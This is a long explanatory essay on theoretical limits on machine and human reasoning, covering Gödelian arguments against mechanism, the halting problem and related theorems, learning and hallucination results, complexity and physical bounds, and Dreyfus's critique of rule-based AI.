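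Stern found a technically valid argument that the mind is not a machine, using a theory of truth in which some sentences are neither true nor false. Let L be the Liar sentence. Every system with ordinary logic can prove "L or not L", but in this theory "L or not L" is not true. A mind that proves only truths therefore cannot match any such system. Stern does not believe the argument, because it implies that every system with ordinary logic is unsound, including ordinary arithmetic. The argument depends on a quirk in how one theory handles the Liar, which is not a good reason to reject the claim that a mind is a machine.

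Gödel hoped that resolving paradoxes of this sort would lead to a clear proof that the mind is not a machine. Koellner's *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II* (2018) tests this hope with DTK, a system in which sentences about truth and provability can apply to themselves without contradiction. Gödel's disjunction is a theorem of DTK, but neither half can be proved or refuted there, and Penrose's argument is invalid in the system. Strengthening the principles about K does not change these results. Koellner also gives reasons to expect the same outcome under any plausible change to the theory of truth.

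In DTK the argument fails at two steps, where Penrose moves from having derived a sentence to calling it true, or to saying that the mind can prove it. These steps are legitimate only for determinate sentences, roughly those with a settled truth value, and Koellner holds that Penrose's sentences are not determinate. Corradini and Galvan (2021), in *Analysis of Penrose's Second Argument Formalised in DTK System*, reply that both steps become legitimate if one interprets the sentences over arithmetic. Even so, their repaired argument proves less than Penrose wanted, because it does not rule out a formal system, and so a machine, that can derive every truth of arithmetic that people know. If such a system exists, the argument shows only that people know at least one truth outside arithmetic that the system cannot derive.

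None of this proves that minds are machines, or that the question has no answer. Someone could still propose a new principle about minds that would settle the question. Stern thinks that the options are running out and that opponents of mechanism should look for an argument that does not use Gödel's theorems.

The logician Solomon Feferman (1995), in *Penrose's Gödelian Argument*, had reached a similar view by a different route. He found a series of technical errors in Penrose's book. For example, Penrose sometimes called a system "sound" if everything it proves is true, and sometimes if only what it proves about computations never stopping has to be true. Feferman did not think these errors alone defeated Penrose's argument, and Penrose accepted the corrections. Feferman also agreed with Penrose that a computational model of the mind is extremely implausible, but wrote that the Gödelian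 argument "does nothing for me personally to bolster that point of view".

Feferman's own reason came from watching how mathematicians work. They use hunches, experience and insight, for which there are no general rules, rather than listing every possible proof until the right one turns up. That is true, but it shows only that mathematicians do not search exhaustively, and neither do the AI systems that proved famous conjectures in 2026.

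Penrose also answered critics who said that the mind might run on an algorithm too complicated for anybody to understand. He doubted that evolution would have produced such an algorithm, because it would have to handle questions beyond standard set theory, which were of no use to our remote ancestors. If engineers produced it instead, for example by training neural networks as AI developers now do, they would know the training procedure, and he thought that a robot could apply his argument to that procedure. But people can know how a system was trained without knowing whether its conclusions are consistent. The robot would have to assume its own soundness, and Chalmers found the contradiction in that assumption.

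### Non-computable physics

Penrose thought that minds have a physical basis. He therefore reasoned that if mathematical understanding is beyond computation, the laws of physics must allow processes that no computer can simulate. He expected a future theory uniting quantum mechanics with gravity to describe these processes.

In quantum mechanics a particle can be in a superposition, a combination of several states, and measuring it yields just one of them. Penrose proposed that large enough superpositions are unstable and collapse by themselves, a process he calls objective reduction. With the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff, he suggested that this happens in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside nerve cells, and that the results adjust the connections between neurons. The selection of which state survives would be the non-computable part.

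For this to work, superpositions would have to collapse in the way Penrose described, and the choice among states would have to follow a non-computable law. He admitted that his reasons for expecting such a law were far from conclusive, and in the closest rival proposals, the choice was purely random. Delicate quantum states would also have to survive in a warm brain and extend across thousands of neurons, including the gaps between them. Penrose agreed that this would be an extraordinary challenge, but he took some encouragement from superconductors, in which large-scale quantum effects persist at −158 °C and perhaps at −23 °C.

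An oracle machine is an imaginary Turing machine with a device that determines whether any given program will stop. Penrose conceded that his reasoning applies to oracle machines too, and to a long series of stronger ones, so the missing physics would also have to go beyond them all. This ought to raise suspicion about the argument, because if it excludes imaginary machines far more powerful than any computer, it may not be about computers. Chalmers had said more or less the same.

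Feferman called the whole effort "quixotic". Chalmers could not see why quantum events in microtubules should produce consciousness any more than computation should. But Penrose also made a claim about performance, predicting that sensitive enough questioning would eventually expose a computer that lacked real understanding. Even if he is right about all of this, engineers who understood the new physics could presumably try to build devices that use it, so the limit would apply to computers and not to everything people might build.

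### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

More recently, two computer scientists have used Gödel's and Turing's methods to prove a theorem about AI systems directly. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, consider a system that receives a problem and either answers it or says "don't know". They define three properties:

- The system is accurate if every answer it gives is correct. Saying "don't know" does not count against it.
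- A group of people trust the system if they assume that it is accurate.
- The system has human-level reasoning if, whenever a human has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has some chance of solving that problem too.

The theorem is that no system has all three. One of the tasks they use is to decide whether a computer program always stops. Call the system A, and suppose for simplicity that A always gives a verdict and always gives the same one. Now write a program that does the following:

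1. Ask A whether this very program always stops.
2. If A answers "yes", loop for ever.
3. If A answers anything else, stop.

If A answers "yes", the program never stops and A is wrong. So an accurate A does not answer "yes", and the program stops. Anyone who assumes that A is accurate can prove in a few lines that the program stops, but A cannot give the correct answer, "yes", without making it false. A is therefore not a human-level reasoner.

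The full proof also covers systems that answer at random or never finish. There, the program receives a program P and a complete record of A examining P. If the record is genuine and ends in "yes", the program runs P on the same input and returns something different from P's result. Otherwise it stops at once. If A could ever answer "yes" about this program, then the program, given its own text and the record of that answer, would have to return an output different from its own.

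Allowing A some error does not help much. Even if every probability A gives that a program will stop is only required to be within 0.25 of the correct value, there is still a program that stops with probability at least 0.99 and for which A always outputs "don't know". In a version about speed, for any number of steps T, there is a program that an accurate A cannot classify in far fewer than T steps, although a proof of fixed length shows that the program does not stop within T steps. A could find this out by running the program for T steps, so people's only advantage here is a faster method.

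The people in the theorem have an advantage over A because they assume that A is accurate. A can also work out that if it is accurate, the program stops. The people then add that A is accurate, which nobody has proved, and if they are wrong, their proof may lead them to a false conclusion. Panigrahy and Sharan call this assumption crucial. It fills the same gap that Putnam found in Lucas's argument, but Lucas needed to know that the machine was consistent, while people here only have to assume that it is accurate.

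A second machine, B, can make the same assumption. With the axiom "A is accurate", B can prove that the program stops. Panigrahy and Sharan's theorem separates A from anyone or anything that assumes A is accurate and can answer without changing what the program does. It doesn't separate human reasoning from every AI system, and they don't claim that it does. Engineers could train a new version of A that gets this program right, but somebody could then write a new program that calls the new version.

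People can be in A's position too. Suppose a program asks Alice whether it will stop, and loops forever if she says "yes". If Alice never makes a false claim, she has to say something else, and the program stops. Bob, who trusts her, can prove this beforehand, and so can a computer that has "Alice is accurate" as an axiom. Alice can see the right answer as clearly as they can, but she cannot give it to the program. So if the definitions apply to people as well, an accurate person whom others trust is not a human-level reasoner either.

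## Limits that hold for every reasoner, human or machine

Alice could not correctly tell the program whether it would stop, and a machine in her place would have failed too. Most of the limits on AI that logicians and computer scientists have proved also apply to people.

### Predicting what a program will do

The halting problem is to determine whether any given computer program will eventually stop or run forever. No program H can solve it in every case, for much the same reason that Panigrahy and Sharan's system A could not. It is always possible to write a program D that runs H on D's own text (a standard trick lets a program obtain its own text) and then does the opposite of what H predicts. So however H works, it is either wrong about D or never gives an answer.

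But each H has its own D, and no single program makes every H fail. If one checker answers "stops" for every program and another always answers "runs for ever", then for any given program, one of them is correct. So the halting theorem rules out a method that works for all programs, but it doesn't identify any particular program that AI could never understand.

Henry Gordon Rice extended the result in his 1951 doctoral thesis to almost everything one might want to know about a program's behaviour. Rice proved that if some programs compute a certain kind of function and others don't, no algorithm can correctly sort the two groups in every case, which is now known as Rice's theorem. Suppose a checker could always recognise programs that square numbers. To find out whether a program P stops, someone could write a new program that takes a number n, runs P, and then returns n². The new program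 squares numbers if P stops and returns nothing if P runs for ever, so the checker could be used to tell whether P stops, whatever program P is. The halting theorem rules that out, so no such checker exists.

It follows that no tool can determine for every program whether it is free of bugs, or for every AI system whether it will ever produce a certain output. But engineers can write their programs in a restricted style that makes a proof possible, and refuse to run any program that comes without one.

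A method that must fail on some cases may still fail very rarely. Hamkins and Miasnikov, in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, studied Turing machines whose tape has a left-hand end. A machine that runs off the end breaks down without halting. A randomly chosen program with many states at first moves left and right at random, and a random walk like this is certain to reach the end eventually. Nearly every program therefore runs off the end before it repeats a state. A checker can detect this by running the program for as many steps as it has states, and the share of programs it gets right approaches 100 per cent as the number of states grows.

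Hamkins and Miasnikov admitted that this was unsatisfactory, because the argument fails for the equally common machines whose tape is endless in both directions. For those machines, they could guarantee an answer for only about 13.5 per cent of programs, the share that contain no instruction to halt. Under some other ways of counting programs, the error rate of every algorithm for deciding whether programs halt stays above a fixed positive level, however long the programs get. Results about "most programs" depend so heavily on how programs are counted that they are a poor guide to the programs people write.

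*LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 2,328 C programs from an international competition for software-checking tools. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 0.98 out of 1 at recognising programs that always stop and 0.97 at recognising those that can run for ever. The models were much worse at proving their answers. When GPT-5 correctly identified a program that could run for ever, it gave a valid proof only 41 per cent of the time.

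The competition gives two points for correctly reporting that a program stops, deducts 32 for wrongly reporting it, and gives zero for "unknown". Sultan and colleagues therefore sampled ten answers from each model and recorded "unknown" unless all the definite verdicts agreed. This raised the score of one of the weaker models, Qwen3-32B, from 225 to 2,895. GPT-5 reached 3,520, enough for second place behind a specialised tool. These results are consistent with the halting theorem, which guarantees only that each model fails on at least one program.

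Strictly speaking, the theorem doesn't apply to programs on real computers, because their memory is finite. Without outside input, such a computer must eventually either stop or return to an earlier configuration and repeat itself forever. An observer with enough memory could always find out which. But a memory of just one million bits has 2^1,000,000 configurations, a number with about 300,000 digits, so waiting for a repeat is hopeless.

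People have tested themselves against the halting problem in the busy beaver game, which the mathematician Tibor Radó introduced in 1962. S(n) is the largest number of steps that a Turing machine with n states and two symbols can take before stopping, if it starts from a blank tape. Anyone who knew S(n) could tell whether such a machine ever stops by running it for S(n) steps, since a machine still running after that will never stop. Therefore, no algorithm can compute S(n) for every n.

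Some individual values can still be proved. In 1963 Radó described S(4) as "entirely hopeless at present", but twenty years later Allen Brady published a proof that it is 107. In 1990 Brady predicted that nobody would ever prove that S(5) is 47,176,870. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues proved it in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (2025), and a computer checked the proof. They had to determine whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts. Algorithms that each handle a large family of machines decided all but 13, which needed individual proofs. One of the 13 starts repeating only after more than 10⁵¹ steps.

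The next value may be much harder to find. According to the bbchallenge wiki's *BB(6)*, finding S(6) requires solving a difficult problem in number theory, because the behaviour of a six-state machine called Antihydra depends on it. Larger machines can encode famous conjectures. Blanchard and colleagues mention a 744-state machine for the Riemann hypothesis. Nobody knew whether it would stop until AI helped to prove the hypothesis in November 2026. They also describe a 748-state machine that stops only if the standard axioms of set theory contradict each other. If those axioms are consistent, the machine runs for ever, but by Gödel's second theorem nobody can prove this from the axioms.

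In all these cases, people work much as a program would, using a collection of methods that each work on some machines. Nobody has a method that works on all of them. Human minds could escape the halting theorem only if they could do something no Turing machine can, and Lucas and Penrose failed to show that they can.

### Learning from examples

In the 1990s the physicist David Wolpert proved what researchers call the no-free-lunch theorems. Averaged over every possible way the world could be, with each equally likely, all learning methods do equally well on cases they have not yet seen. (Wolpert and William Macready proved a similar result for methods that search for the best of many options.)

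Suppose the weather on each of three days is either dry (0) or wet (1), which gives eight possible histories. Two forecasters see the first two days and predict the third. One always predicts that the third day will be like the second, and the other always predicts the opposite.

| Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | "Same as day 2" | "Opposite of day 2" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | right | wrong |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | wrong | right |
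| 0 | 1 | 0 | wrong | right |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | right | wrong |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | right | wrong |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | wrong | right |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | wrong | right |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | right | wrong |

Every forecaster, however clever, is right four times out of eight, because each pair of days can be followed by a dry day or a wet one, and a prediction can match only one of them.

Now suppose the weather changes at most once in three days. That removes the histories 0, 1, 0 and 1, 0, 1. The first forecaster is right in four of the remaining six cases and the second in two. A single assumption about the world is enough to make one method better than the other.

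The theorems give every possible history equal weight, and almost all of those histories are noise. Of all the strings of a thousand 0s and 1s, fewer than one in 500,000 can be produced by a program at least 20 bits shorter than the string itself. The actual world, with its seasons, physical laws and grammar, is far more regular. So the theorems rule out a learner that needs no assumptions, but not one that learns everything about the actual world faster than any human. People make assumptions too. David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century that nobody can prove that the future will resemble the past without already assuming it.

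Even if the world follows some rule, no learner can master every possible rule. In the 2006 paper *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, considered programs that predict the next symbol in a sequence of 0s and 1s. These programs have unlimited time and data, and to count as learning a sequence they need only stop making mistakes eventually. Each sequence is generated by a computer program, so it has a rule behind it.

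Legg showed how to construct, for any predictor, a sequence that defeats it. A second program runs the predictor and prints the opposite of each prediction, so the predictor is wrong every time. A predictor that predicts at random does no better than tossing a coin, because the second program can print whichever symbol the predictor is less likely to choose.

The second program is only slightly longer than the predictor, because it is the predictor plus an instruction to reverse the output. Legg measured the complexity of a sequence by the length of the shortest program that prints it, and the complexity of a predictor in the same way. A predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to n must therefore have a complexity of about n. If it were much simpler, the sequence that defeats it would also have a complexity below n, and so would be one of those it is supposed to learn.

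Such predictors do exist. One of them runs all programs of length n or less side by side and discards those whose output doesn't match the data so far. To determine how long to wait for the rest, it needs the number of these programs that go on printing for ever. That number exists for every n, but the halting theorem implies that no algorithm can compute it for every n.

Legg also showed that there is a limit, in any formal system, to how strong a predictor can be proven to be. Suppose a program searches through all the system's proofs for one showing that some predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n. If it finds one, it prints that predictor. The program can be short, because it contains only the system's rules and the number n, and writing down even a million takes just 20 bits. But any such predictor has a complexity of about n, so no program much shorter than n bits can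 print it. For large n, the search program is much shorter than that. It therefore never finds such a proof, which means the system contains none.

Legg estimated that for reasonable choices of formal system the barrier appears when n is around 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of ordinary computer text. A modern AI system is vastly larger. Engineers can still build and test a predictor above this barrier, but they cannot prove within the formal system that it is that strong. Legg concluded that work on very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental, which fairly describes how AI has developed since.

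However, the sequences behind these theorems take so long to generate that nobody would ever see more than their first few symbols. Legg proved that one short predictor learns every sequence whose nth symbol takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to compute, so only slower sequences can require a complex predictor. That short predictor is itself far too slow to use in practice. The same limits apply to people, provided that a computer could simulate their guesses, because it could then print the opposite of whatever they expect.

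### False answers from language models

Language models sometimes state falsehoods fluently and confidently, which researchers call hallucination. Several quite different theorems suggest that this is unavoidable. Karpowicz (2025) summarises the main ones in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*.

Xu and colleagues proved in 2024 that no language model can learn every computable function, so every model must answer some question wrongly. Their reasoning is like Legg's. They number the models and the questions, and define the correct answer to each question to differ from the answer given by the model with the same number, so every model is wrong at least once. But these correct answers are defined only to make the models wrong, and the theorem doesn't establish how often a model will be wrong about chemistry or train times. Suzuki and colleagues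 proved in 2025 that with enough good training data, hallucinations can become statistically negligible. The two results are compatible because a model that gets some questions wrong can still make errors very rarely.

Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved that a calibrated model must hallucinate at a rate at least as high as the share of facts that appeared exactly once in its training data. A model is calibrated if, for example, about 80 per cent of the claims to which it assigns a probability of 80 per cent are true. Suppose a model learns the birthdays of obscure people from old newspapers, and a fifth of those birthdays appear only once. At least about a fifth of the birthdays it produces for such people will be wrong. If many facts appear only once, many others probably never appear at all, and the training data gives a calibrated model no basis for picking out the true dates from other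 plausible ones.

A person who had to name strangers' birthdays would also get most of them wrong, but a person would normally say "I don't know". All these theorems about false answers assume that the model gives a substantive answer, so they rule out only a system that always answers and is never wrong. A system that replies "I don't know" to everything never states a falsehood, and one that does so only when it is unsure can answer many questions and make few mistakes.

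Karpowicz thinks that abstaining has a drawback too. In one example, a model has information that two countries were negotiating and that one of them wanted a trade agreement, but not about how the talks ended. Asked about the outcome, the model can make up a 15 per cent cut in tariffs, which is false. It can answer that it has no information, which leaves out the information it does have. Or it can report the negotiations and add that it has no information about the result. Karpowicz counts this last answer as a compromise because users may find it irritating, though most people would probably call it the right answer.

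Karpowicz's own theorems are about confidence, and he says they don't prove that any answer must be false. He treats a model as a set of components that each contribute to the choice of the next word. If two components each favour a word by odds of 3 to 1 and the model adds up their contributions in the usual way, the combined odds are 9 to 1, so the model is more confident than either component. Under his accounting rules, a model cannot always avoid this excess, but the excess can be justified. If two independent witnesses are each right three times out of four, and they agree on a yes-or-no question that started at even odds, the odds that they are right are 9 to 1.

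### Problems that take too long

Some problems have a method that always works but takes too long to be useful. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) uses the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Checking a proposed group is easy because it has only 44,850 pairs of people. But with three billion users there are about 10^2,229 possible groups, and nobody knows a way to find the right one that is significantly faster than trying them all.

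P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as n² or n³. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution that quickly. A fast method for any one of tens of thousands of problems in NP, including the general version of the Facebook problem, would give a fast method for all of them. Most experts believe that no such method exists, which would mean that P ≠ NP. The question was still open on 3 December 2026, when Computational Complexity advised readers not to expect AI to settle it soon.

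If P ≠ NP, no algorithm can solve every case of these problems quickly, however good the hardware. Nothing suggests that people would do better, and nobody finds large groups of mutual friends by intuition. But the limit concerns the worst cases and implies very little about the cases people care about. For example, finding a proof of a given length is one of these hard problems, yet mathematicians and AI systems have found long proofs of many famous theorems.

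AI systems have now proved a close relative of P ≠ NP. For a square table of four numbers with a and b in the first row and c and d in the second, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables, both are sums of a huge number of products, but the minus signs in the determinant allow a shortcut. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that on 23 November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that the permanent has no comparable shortcut. For a square table with n rows, calculating the permanent by addition and multiplication takes a number of steps that grows faster than every fixed power of n. This bound is still far below the roughly 2ⁿ steps of the best known method, and it applies only to calculations by addition and multiplication, so P versus NP remains open.

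When an exact solution takes too long, an approximate one may be good enough. Suppose a company wants to split its staff between two offices to separate as many feuding pairs as possible. Tossing a coin for each person separates half the pairs on average. In the 1990s Michel Goemans and David Williamson found a fast method that guarantees about 87.8 per cent of the best possible result, and for thirty years nobody knew whether a fast method could do better.

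Subhash Khot's Unique Games Conjecture implies that none can, if P ≠ NP. OpenAI released an AI system's proof of the conjecture on 6 October 2026, with a version that the proof checker Lean can verify. Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse* that, as a result, doing even slightly better than one standard technique is as hard as solving any problem in NP, for a range of problems. For the two offices, a fast method that guaranteed 88 per cent in every case would show that P = NP. So some compromises are out of reach too, though a program may still find a nearly perfect division for the staff of an actual company.

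Experts can be wrong about efficiency limits that they have not proved. One of the hard problems in NP is to decide whether n true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of simple conditions, and trying every combination takes 2ⁿ steps. The exponential time hypothesis was that, for some fixed c above zero, every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps. Hundreds of papers relied on it. *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026) reports that an OpenAI system proved it false in October 2026 and that Lean verified the proof. This means that however small c is, some algorithm needs fewer than 2^(cn) steps once n is large enough. P ≠ NP may still be true, because a method can beat all these bounds and still take more steps than any fixed power of n.

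Another example is the 1971 conjecture by Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen that multiplying two n-digit numbers takes at least on the order of n log n steps. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of results, lists a faster method. Unlike the halting theorem, which has been proved, a conjectured limit on efficiency may reflect the methods people have tried more than what is possible, even if many experts believe in it.

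### What physics allows

The last group of limits comes from physics. These limits hold for any computer made of known matter, including brains. They are not strictly a priori, because they depend on laws and constants discovered by experiment, and a better theory could change them.

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvin. At body temperature, about 310 kelvin, this is roughly 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, and a device using the same power at the same temperature could erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second.

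Estimates of how much computing the brain does vary enormously, but 10¹⁵ simple operations a second is a common mid-range figure. Even if each operation erased a thousand bits, Landauer's bound would still allow nearly 7,000 times as many operations for the energy the brain uses. The bound applies only to erasing information, so a computer that never erased any could in principle use even less energy, although nobody has built a useful one.

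No signal can travel faster than light, which covers 300,000 kilometres a second. That is 2.5 million times the speed of the fastest nerve signals, which travel at about 120 metres a second, so the limit matters more for very large computers. A fast nerve signal crosses a brain in little more than one thousandth of a second, while light takes about 42 thousandths of a second to travel the width of the Earth. The two sides of a planet-sized computer could exchange only about a dozen messages and replies a second, so a machine that large would have to do most of its thinking locally.

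The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated in 2000 how fast one kilogram of matter could compute. In quantum mechanics, a system with energy E can change from one state to a completely distinct one at most 2E/πħ times a second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. If all the kilogram's mass were available as energy, E would be mc², or 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, and the limit would be about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second, which is 5 × 10³⁵ times the estimate for the brain. This limit doesn't predict what engineers will build, since Lloyd's computer would be a ball of plasma at hundreds of millions of degrees. But it is so high that it gives no reason to expect machines to stop near human ability.

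Searching through every possibility quickly uses up this advantage. Suppose a computer has to try every setting of a row of on-off switches, at one operation per setting. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, it could try every setting of 74 switches in a year. Lloyd's kilogram could do the same for 193 switches. A 256-bit encryption key is equivalent to 256 switches, and trying every key would take Lloyd's kilogram about 500 million times the present age of the universe. Lloyd later estimated that the whole observable universe could have performed at most about 10¹²⁰ operations since it began, far too few to check the 10^2,229 groups in the example of 300 Facebook friends.

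## Dreyfus's argument that skill cannot be reduced to rules

The theorems and physical bounds discussed so far have little to do with everyday skills such as following a conversation or pouring a drink. The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought computers would fail to master these skills. Dreyfus (1972), in *What Computers Can't Do*, argued that people behave intelligently without following rules, whereas a digital computer can only apply rules to separate pieces of data. He drew on the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, about whom he taught a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the 1960s. Dreyfus (2007) recalled in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed* that students from MIT's AI laboratory would come to the course and tell him they were succeeding where two thousand years of philosophy had failed.

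### Four assumptions behind early AI

In the 1960s most AI researchers wrote programs that manipulated symbols according to hand-written rules, and many were very optimistic. Dreyfus quotes Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, who expected machines to be able to do any human work within twenty years. Dreyfus thought this optimism depended on four assumptions that nobody had justified.

The biological assumption is that the brain works with on/off switches, as a digital computer does. People make the comparison because a nerve cell either fires or doesn't. Dreyfus replied that a device is digital only if each pulse stands for a symbol. If the information lies in how fast the pulses come, which can vary continuously, the device is analogue, like a slide rule. He thought the evidence favoured an analogue brain. He added that even a digital brain would not help his opponents much, because its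 cells might be connected at random, with no program of rules to discover.

The psychological assumption is that the mind works by applying rules to pieces of information, mostly without the person noticing. This could be true even if the brain isn't digital. Simon and his colleague Allen Newell tested the assumption by comparing the steps of a program with what people said while solving problems. They reported that one program explained everything one person did, with five exceptions. Dreyfus compared this to Galileo announcing a law of falling bodies that held for all but five objects. Researchers could always suppose that people went through the missing steps unconsciously, but that assumes what the comparison was meant to test.

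A weaker claim is that rules can describe whatever people do in an orderly way, even if people don't follow those rules, and that a computer could use them to do the same thing. Dreyfus called this the epistemological assumption. His example is a cyclist, who stays upright by steering along a series of curves. The curvature is inversely proportional to the square of the speed, but the cyclist doesn't need to know this.

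Dreyfus did not think such descriptions would be enough to produce something like conversation. A rule is useful only to someone who can tell when it applies. If that takes a second rule, the second needs a third, and so on without end. Dreyfus took this regress from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. The regress has to stop somewhere, because people do talk to each other. Dreyfus thought it stops for people when the situation makes it obvious what to do. He argued that a computer is not in a situation, so its regress could stop only at data that need no interpretation.

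The ontological assumption is that everything that intelligent behaviour depends on can be divided into facts that are independent of each other and of the situation. Marvin Minsky, who ran MIT's AI laboratory, guessed that a machine would need about a hundred thousand items of knowledge to behave sensibly in ordinary life, and a million for very great intelligence. He suggested that anyone who doubted these figures multiply them by ten.

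Dreyfus doubted that any number of facts would be enough. He discussed an example from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, in which a child finds a lost toy box and the story continues, "The box was in the pen." Readers know at once that this is a playpen. Toy boxes don't fit inside fountain pens, but how much that fact matters depends on the situation. If someone whispered the same sentence in a James Bond film, "pen" could well mean a fountain pen.

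### Deciding what matters at the races

Dreyfus's best-known example is a person betting on a horse race. The racing form gives facts such as the horse's age, its jockey, its past results and the competition. Dreyfus accepted that a program that used only these facts might do better than the average bettor. But other facts are sometimes decisive. The horse may be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey may have just had a fight with the owner.

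The philosopher Charles Taylor extended the example by supposing that the jockey's mother died yesterday. A bettor who sees the death notice in the newspaper, and knows that this jockey is easily upset, bets against the form. A program could store the fact that people often perform badly after a death in the family, but nobody would have classified it as a fact about horse racing, because it applies equally to exams, surgery and many other things.

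The program could instead retrieve every fact it has stored about horses, jockeys and men. Taylor remarked that this would include all its facts about centaurs. It would also include the news that the jockey's second cousin had become a dogcatcher in another city. To determine which facts matter, the program would have to work out how each might affect the race, and Dreyfus thought it would never finish. If it left out some facts to save time, it would sometimes leave out one that a person would have noticed.

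A programmer might try to solve this by having the machine first recognise what kind of situation it is in, then consider only the facts that matter in such situations. But the machine also needs relevant facts to recognise the situation. For example, people's clothes help to identify a social occasion, while the number of insects in the room usually doesn't. To know which facts are relevant, the machine must already have recognised some wider context, and recognising that context raises the same problem. The widest context is human life, which people never have to identify from a list of features.

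The bettor doesn't seem to do any of this. According to Taylor, someone who wants to pick a winner already sees the race as a struggle that could go wrong in various ways, so a death in the jockey's family stands out to them, but not a cousin's new job.

AI researchers call one version of this difficulty the frame problem. When something changes, a program has to determine which of its stored facts are out of date without checking all of them. Dreyfus gives the example of a teacher who opens the classroom windows if it gets too warm and ignores the chalk dust in the corners. The teacher never has to work out that writing "open windows" on the board won't open them.

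### The body, the situation and human needs

Dreyfus's account of how people manage this comes from phenomenology, the branch of philosophy that tries to describe experience as it is for the person who has it. In one of his examples, somebody reaches for a glass of water and gets milk by mistake. The first sip tastes of neither water nor milk, and the person wants to spit it out. Once the person thinks of milk, they can recognize the details of the taste, including whether the milk is fresh or sour. Dreyfus concluded that people start from a rough expectation of the whole and use it to make sense of the parts, while a computer has to build the whole from the parts.

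The French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty thought that the body supplies these expectations. People can feel that a cloth is silk only if they move their fingers over it in the right way. Someone who knows how a rough surface feels to the hand can also recognise it with a foot. People learning a skill such as driving or dancing often begin by following rules, but at some point their movements become smooth and they stop thinking about the rules. Dreyfus did not believe that the rules had simply become unconscious.

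To show how a skill might develop without any geometry, Dreyfus imagined a person waving a hand at random until it touched something and satisfied a need. The person could then repeat the movement. This is an odd example for an argument against computers, because it closely resembles reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a reward.

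The last part of the account concerns needs, which determine what a situation offers. Programmers can give a machine a list of goals, but Dreyfus thought that people often discover what they need only when they get it. A man who falls in love comes to need one particular woman, whom he did not need before, and he sees his earlier life as having lacked her. This discovery changes the importance of everything else in his life, and Dreyfus thought that scientific and religious revolutions did the same for whole communities. He described human nature as malleable, and if he was right, no fixed list of needs could be complete. The philosopher Catherine Malabou later ascribed a related plasticity to intelligence.

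### Which premises are a priori

The argument can be set out in five steps:

1. To behave intelligently in everyday life, an agent has to pick out what is relevant from an unlimited number of facts.
2. A digital computer can do this only by applying explicit rules to facts whose meaning is fixed.
3. What is relevant depends on the situation, and rules for recognising situations lead to an endless regress.
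4. So a digital computer cannot behave intelligently in everyday life.
5. People can, because their bodies and needs put them in a situation from the start.

Step 3 comes closest to an a priori premise, but it also needs a factual claim. A herring gull chick responds automatically to a red spot when it feeds. If human life contained enough such signals, each with the same meaning everywhere, a program could start from them and the regress would stop. Dreyfus thought the evidence was against this, and he described his case as a set of "conditional in principle arguments". Steps 1 and 5 describe human life, and they may be accurate, but they depend on observation.

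Step 2, the linking premise, is mainly about the programs of the time, and Dreyfus knew of possible exceptions. He noted that a computer could simulate a network of randomly connected nerve cells, which would not be a program of the kind he was attacking. He also left open whether a computer could start with a few fixed responses, like a baby, and learn the rest, as Turing had proposed in 1950. He doubted it would work, because he could not see how a child gets from fixed responses to flexible ones, but he admitted that the question went beyond the psychology and computing of his day.

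Dreyfus also saw no reason in principle why people could not build an artificial agent with a body, if they used parts sufficiently like human ones. So even if the whole argument is sound, it establishes a design limit only on machines that work with explicit facts and rules, not on every possible AI.

### Rules of conduct and laws of behaviour

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing had answered a simpler version of the argument, which he called the argument from informality of behaviour. A driver's rule might be to stop at a red light and go at a green one, but a fault could make both lights appear together. No set of rules seems to cover every case. Some people reasoned that anyone who lived by a complete set of rules would be a machine, and concluded that people are not machines because nobody lives that way.

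Turing rejected the argument that people can't be machines because they have no complete set of rules of conduct. Even if anything governed by such rules would be a machine, something without them could be one too, just as someone who doesn't live in Paris may still live in France. He also distinguished rules of conduct, which people can consciously follow, from laws of behaviour, such as the law that a man will squeak if you pinch him. People may obey complete laws of behaviour without having complete rules of conduct.

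Watching people and failing to find laws of behavior does not show that there are none. Turing had written a small program that replied to any sixteen-digit number with another number, and he defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the next one.

Dreyfus accepted the distinction. He agreed that the human body obeys physical laws and that a digital computer could in principle simulate a nervous system by solving the equations that describe it. But he denied that this would help AI researchers, because the computer would be processing information about chemistry, and they wanted programs that processed information about the world, such as facts about horses and jockeys. This is a reasonable objection to a theory of how people think, but a weak one to claims about what machines can do, because a good enough simulation of a bettor would place the same bets as the bettor.

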